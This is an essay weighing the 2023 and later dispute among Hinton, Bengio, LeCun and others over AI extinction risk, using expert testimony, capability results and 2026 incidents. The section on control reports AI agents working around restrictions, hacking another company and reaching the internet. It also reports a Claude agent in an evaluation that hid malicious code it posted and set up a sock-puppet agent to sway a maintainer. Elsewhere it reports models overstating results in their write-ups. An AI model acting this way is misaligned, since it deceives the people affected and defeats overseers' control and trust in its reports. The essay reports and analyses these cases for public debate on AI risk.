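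None of this bears on whether the distant danger is real. The critics argued more broadly that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects, called much of that talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Melanie Mitchell had said much the same in Toronto. Byrnes replied that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, and that the complaint is circular, because attention to extinction would hardly be a distraction if AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

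Regulators have limited time, however, so the critics could be right that warnings about long-term risk draw attention away from present harms, even if they are wrong about the risk itself. The early signs were mixed at worst. The White House invited company heads that week to discuss both near-term and long-term risks, and in June European lawmakers approved rules for AI.

### Ng's objection and the charge of self-interest

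Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in early June that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He respected Hinton and Bengio and promised to ask people who might be able to explain it. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had published several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but he only sketched them, and each relied on a system far more capable than any that existed. Byrnes argued that a danger can deserve attention before anyone has a tested model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, nobody would demand a validated extinction model before taking the threat seriously. Ng could fairly reply that the astronomers in this example have already observed the threat.

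Ng also questioned whether the alarm served technology companies. In June he suggested that efforts to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons took regulators' time away from privacy, transparency and competition rules, which technology companies would find less convenient. By late October he was making nearly the opposite complaint, telling the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors. He also feared rules that would suppress open-source AI. Both problems could occur together if governments wrote rules that only large companies could afford to follow and neglected the ones those companies disliked.

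LeCun's version was milder. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, he wrote, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used". He thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, and that they believed they could be trusted with AI when the public could not.

Hinton answered Ng on X, formerly Twitter. The accusation fit Hinton poorly because he had left Google before issuing his warning. It also fit Bengio poorly, since he was the only one of the three prize-winners who had not gone to work for a technology giant. That same month, he and Hinton joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which was unlikely to please the industry. The accusation is more plausible against executives who signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, though the danger can be real even if their companies profit from it.

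LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away, and limits on open-source AI would have hurt it. According to DailyAI, Tegmark wrote on 29 October that warnings from people such as Hinton and Bengio could not be refuted with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun had already told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

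## Where the two sides part, and what has been learned since

Most people who read about Hinton's resignation could not check his argument about learning algorithms or LeCun's about planning, so they had to decide how much to trust each man. Later events have done little to settle that question, but they have provided much evidence about how fast AI would improve and whether people could control it.

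### How much a pioneer's opinion should count

Hinton was a good witness because he had worked on neural networks for half a century, had every professional reason to want people to think well of them, and had recently changed his mind. People seldom adopt a view that makes their own life's work look dangerous unless something has persuaded them. In *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, a LessWrong discussion from October 2024, just after Hinton won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, one participant argued that his concern was evidence that worrying about extinction "isn't silly". This is a weaker claim than saying the worry is correct, and much easier to defend. Hinton is also an apparent counterexample to the view that only cranks and salesmen fear AI.

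Hinton gave up less by resigning than it might seem. He was 75 and had said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he would probably have stopped soon anyway. After the Financial Times interviewed him in 2025, a Hacker News commenter asked whether he was now claiming that he had left Google to watch Netflix. He could have left both to retire and to warn about AI risk. Being close to retirement makes him more credible, because he had less to lose by being honest, but it also makes his departure weak evidence of how strongly he believed what he said.

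The Hacker News thread on that interview, as mirrored on the site frontpage, opens with a user asking for a second opinion from somebody who "actually specializes in LLMs" (large language models). Another user replied that Hinton was one of the "godfathers" of deep learning. The first commenter responded that Hinton had admitted he didn't understand how language models work, but supplied no quotation. Elsewhere in the thread, a user called Hinton a "poster boy" for other people's success. Someone else replied "Show some respect, son!" and listed Hinton's achievements, including the backpropagation paper, two decades of keeping the field alive with almost no funding, and teaching Ilya Sutskever.

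The demand for a specialist has some merit. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a LessWrong essay from 2023, points out that the three prize-winners each had 30 to 40 years' experience but had produced only one big paper between them in the previous five years, so they knew less about the details of the newest models than the people building them. It still concludes that their opinions deserve more weight than most other sources, partly because they had stuck with neural networks when most of the field had not, but it gives any single expert less weight on this risk than on most other problems. It also suggests that they were right about neural networks partly for the wrong reason, since they expected the networks to work because brains do, but backpropagation bears little resemblance to how brains learn.

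According to a comment under the essay, Hinton became worried while working on a more brain-like way of training networks, when he realised that backpropagation was going to be better. This makes his expertise look more relevant, because he was drawing on his own research when he judged how well networks learn. But neither he nor anyone else had comparable experience of what a superintelligent system would do with its abilities.

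Forecasting is yet another skill. One Hacker News commenter cited Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* to argue that experts are often worse than laymen at predicting large developments. Another said that helping to invent a technology does not make someone an expert on its economic impact. That was a fair complaint about the Financial Times interview, in which Hinton predicted massive unemployment and "a huge rise in profits". A third commenter asked why profits would stay high if every competitor could use the same AI.

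### The radiology forecast

Critics of Hinton's judgement usually start with his 2016 prediction about radiologists. He said people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. A commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* worked out in 2023 that the longer deadline would fall in November 2026.

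That deadline has passed. In the 2025 thread, one commenter cited a US News ranking of radiology as the seventh-best-paying job in America that year, with demand rising. They had also asked an AI chatbot about radiologists and received an article about a shortage of them, though the article looked rather like spam. This is thin evidence, but a profession short of staff in late 2025 is very unlikely to become unnecessary by the end of 2026.

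Hinton's forecast about radiologists was more accurate about the technology. One LessWrong commenter thought in 2023 that deep learning already beat the average radiologist at many tasks, but that Hinton had been wrong about the effect on society. Besides reading images, some radiologists use them to guide surgery, for example to block a blood vessel, which is much harder to automate. When deep learning sped up part of ophthalmologists' work, they used the time saved to do more of it. A Hacker News commenter added that medicine certifies new technology slowly and that legal liability for a machine's mistakes is quite different from liability for a doctor's. Another commenter knew people who had chosen different careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

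This is a strong reason to discount what Hinton says about jobs, because AI's effect on jobs depends on hospitals, regulators and customers as well as on what AI can do. It is a weaker reason to discount his fear of losing control of AI, because a system that could manipulate people would not need a regulator's approval first. Still, he was wrong about something he called completely obvious, so his confidence should count for less on any subject.

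### How far testimony should move a reader

A short example shows how to combine such testimony. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Suppose also that a pioneer in Hinton's position would raise the alarm with a probability of 60 per cent if the risk were serious and 20 per cent if it were not. The reader should then adjust the odds as follows:

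new odds = old odds × (chance of the alarm if the risk is serious ÷ chance of the alarm if it is not)

The old odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 3, so the new odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. A second, independent witness who was just as reliable would triple the odds again, making them 9 to 9, a probability of 50 per cent.

Bengio's view was not independent of Hinton's in this sense. The two had spent decades in the same small field and relied on the same argument about digital copies, and Hinton had commented on a draft of Bengio's main essay, so whatever misled one of them could easily have misled the other. Once Hinton had spoken, Bengio's agreement might have been 90 per cent likely if the risk was serious and 75 per cent likely if it wasn't. On these figures the ratio is only 1.2, and the probability that the risk is serious rises from 25 to about 29 per cent.

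LeCun's dissent has to count too. If a pioneer had a 40 per cent chance of dismissing the danger when it was serious and an 80 per cent chance when it was not, his dissent would halve the odds that it is serious and lower the probability to about 17 per cent. LeCun is hard to dismiss as uninformed, because he had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and knew much of what Hinton knew. Other eminent sceptics include Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and complained that talk of it had become the dominant discourse.

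The reader in this example ends up somewhat more worried than before, though different ratios would give a different answer. Someone who has followed the arguments should give testimony even less weight. If Hinton's reasons have already persuaded a reader, giving them extra weight because Hinton believes them counts the same evidence twice.

### Whether AI would soon match people

In May 2023 Hinton thought AI was very close to being more intelligent than people, while LeCun expected that to take many years and thought language models lacked something essential. Neither made a forecast precise enough to score. Hinton later told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, and that a system with humanlike cognitive abilities could arrive in ten years or less (Nolan, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

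In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude far outpaced him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

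This is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems descended from the chatbots of 2023 can't reason. LeCun had already allowed for such results. In Seoul on 12 October he said that AI mostly replayed knowledge people had built up, except in mathematics and software development, as reported in Korean by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Those are large exceptions, especially since AI developers use software to build more AI. In both fields, unlike in most human work, a computer can check the result by verifying a proof or running a program, so a system can make many attempts and find out which ones worked.

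*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is too unreliable for handling dishes, as in LeCun's dishwasher example, but much better than his 2023 remarks, taken at face value, would have suggested.

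Results on ordinary paid work are similar. The Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index was introduced. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for the company's newest public model, which still falls short on most projects.

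Hinton now thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help, according to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. The evidence is mixed. By late 2026, AI was speeding up human researchers considerably but had not replaced them. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But when Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) adds that the models' write-ups overstated their results.

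Hinton has been closer to right than LeCun about how fast AI would progress, but LeCun may yet be right that AI needs a different design to understand the physical world. He argues that robots need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what to do next, as people do. He has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, which gives him a commercial reason to criticize language models, though he held the same opinion of them at Meta, which made them.

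### Whether people can keep control

The 2023 dispute about control rested largely on analogies, including ones to babies, orangutans and jet engines. By late 2026 there were actual incidents to argue about. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

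*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a stranger case, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described in Toronto in November. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable.

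These incidents fill part of the gap in Hinton's 2023 argument. He had predicted that systems would find their own subgoals and might manipulate people to reach them. LeCun had replied that a system would seek control only if someone designed it to. As far as anyone has reported, nobody designed Claude to invent a supporter for its request. The agent had a task that a person was blocking, and deception was a way to get past that person.

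These incidents do not show that AI is likely to cause extinction. An agent that deceives someone to finish an assigned task may have no lasting aims and no interest in power beyond that task. People discovered the incidents, and the damage Anthropic described was small, whereas a system that threatened humanity would have to keep overcoming organised resistance. But the incidents do not show that the risk is low either, because developers can disclose only what they have noticed, and a more capable system might be better at hiding what it did.

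LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of this. But a system that does what people asked by means they never wanted is very close to what Hinton and Bengio had warned about. In 2023 LeCun gave the reassurance that engineers would make AI safe or not deploy it. That is less reassuring if many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, as he now says.

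Some critics accept that AI poses serious risks and reject only the talk of imminent extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. The incidents of 2026 fit his position about as well as Hinton's.

### Where the three prize-winners stood in late 2026

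Hinton has become more worried. In the CBS interview he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, calling the figure a "wild guess". In November 2026 he told Kennedy there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though he thought people could still do a lot to prevent it. He also said humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). In the same interview he warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident "this year or next", such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. That period ends with 2027, but he said only that an incident could happen, so its absence would not prove him wrong.

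He gave his reasons at the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety that he hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hinton objected that a system can learn to give answers people like without adopting the goals they intended. He compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". The point about ratings improves on his 2023 case because it identifies a specific weakness in a method developers use. The Claude agent's behaviour gives some reason to take his objection seriously.

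Christiano, who helped develop that technique and gave the lectures, went much further. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He hoped governments would slow development and lower the risk. Hinton has not adopted Christiano's estimate in any of these interviews.

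On 13 November Hinton joined European leaders in Dublin to discuss AI (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). His message was that humanity could be "toast" if AI proves impossible to control (Burne, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, 2026). His view of remedies has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2023 he thought it naive to expect anyone to stop developing AI, but he now wants to slow development down. He told Kennedy he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first.

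Bengio has moved the same way. In April 2023, he distanced himself from much of what other people had written about existential risk. In 2026, he gave CBS News the warning quoted in its headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. That advice is a gamble, since the staff who leave would presumably be the ones most likely to object from inside.

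LeCun's view has hardly changed. He told Forlini he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called warnings of extinction from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "incredibly destructive". In Seoul he said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that present systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate people.

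Gradual progress would give people warnings, but they would still have to act on them. OpenAI did act when its research model reached the internet. It stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, then resumed without live internet access.
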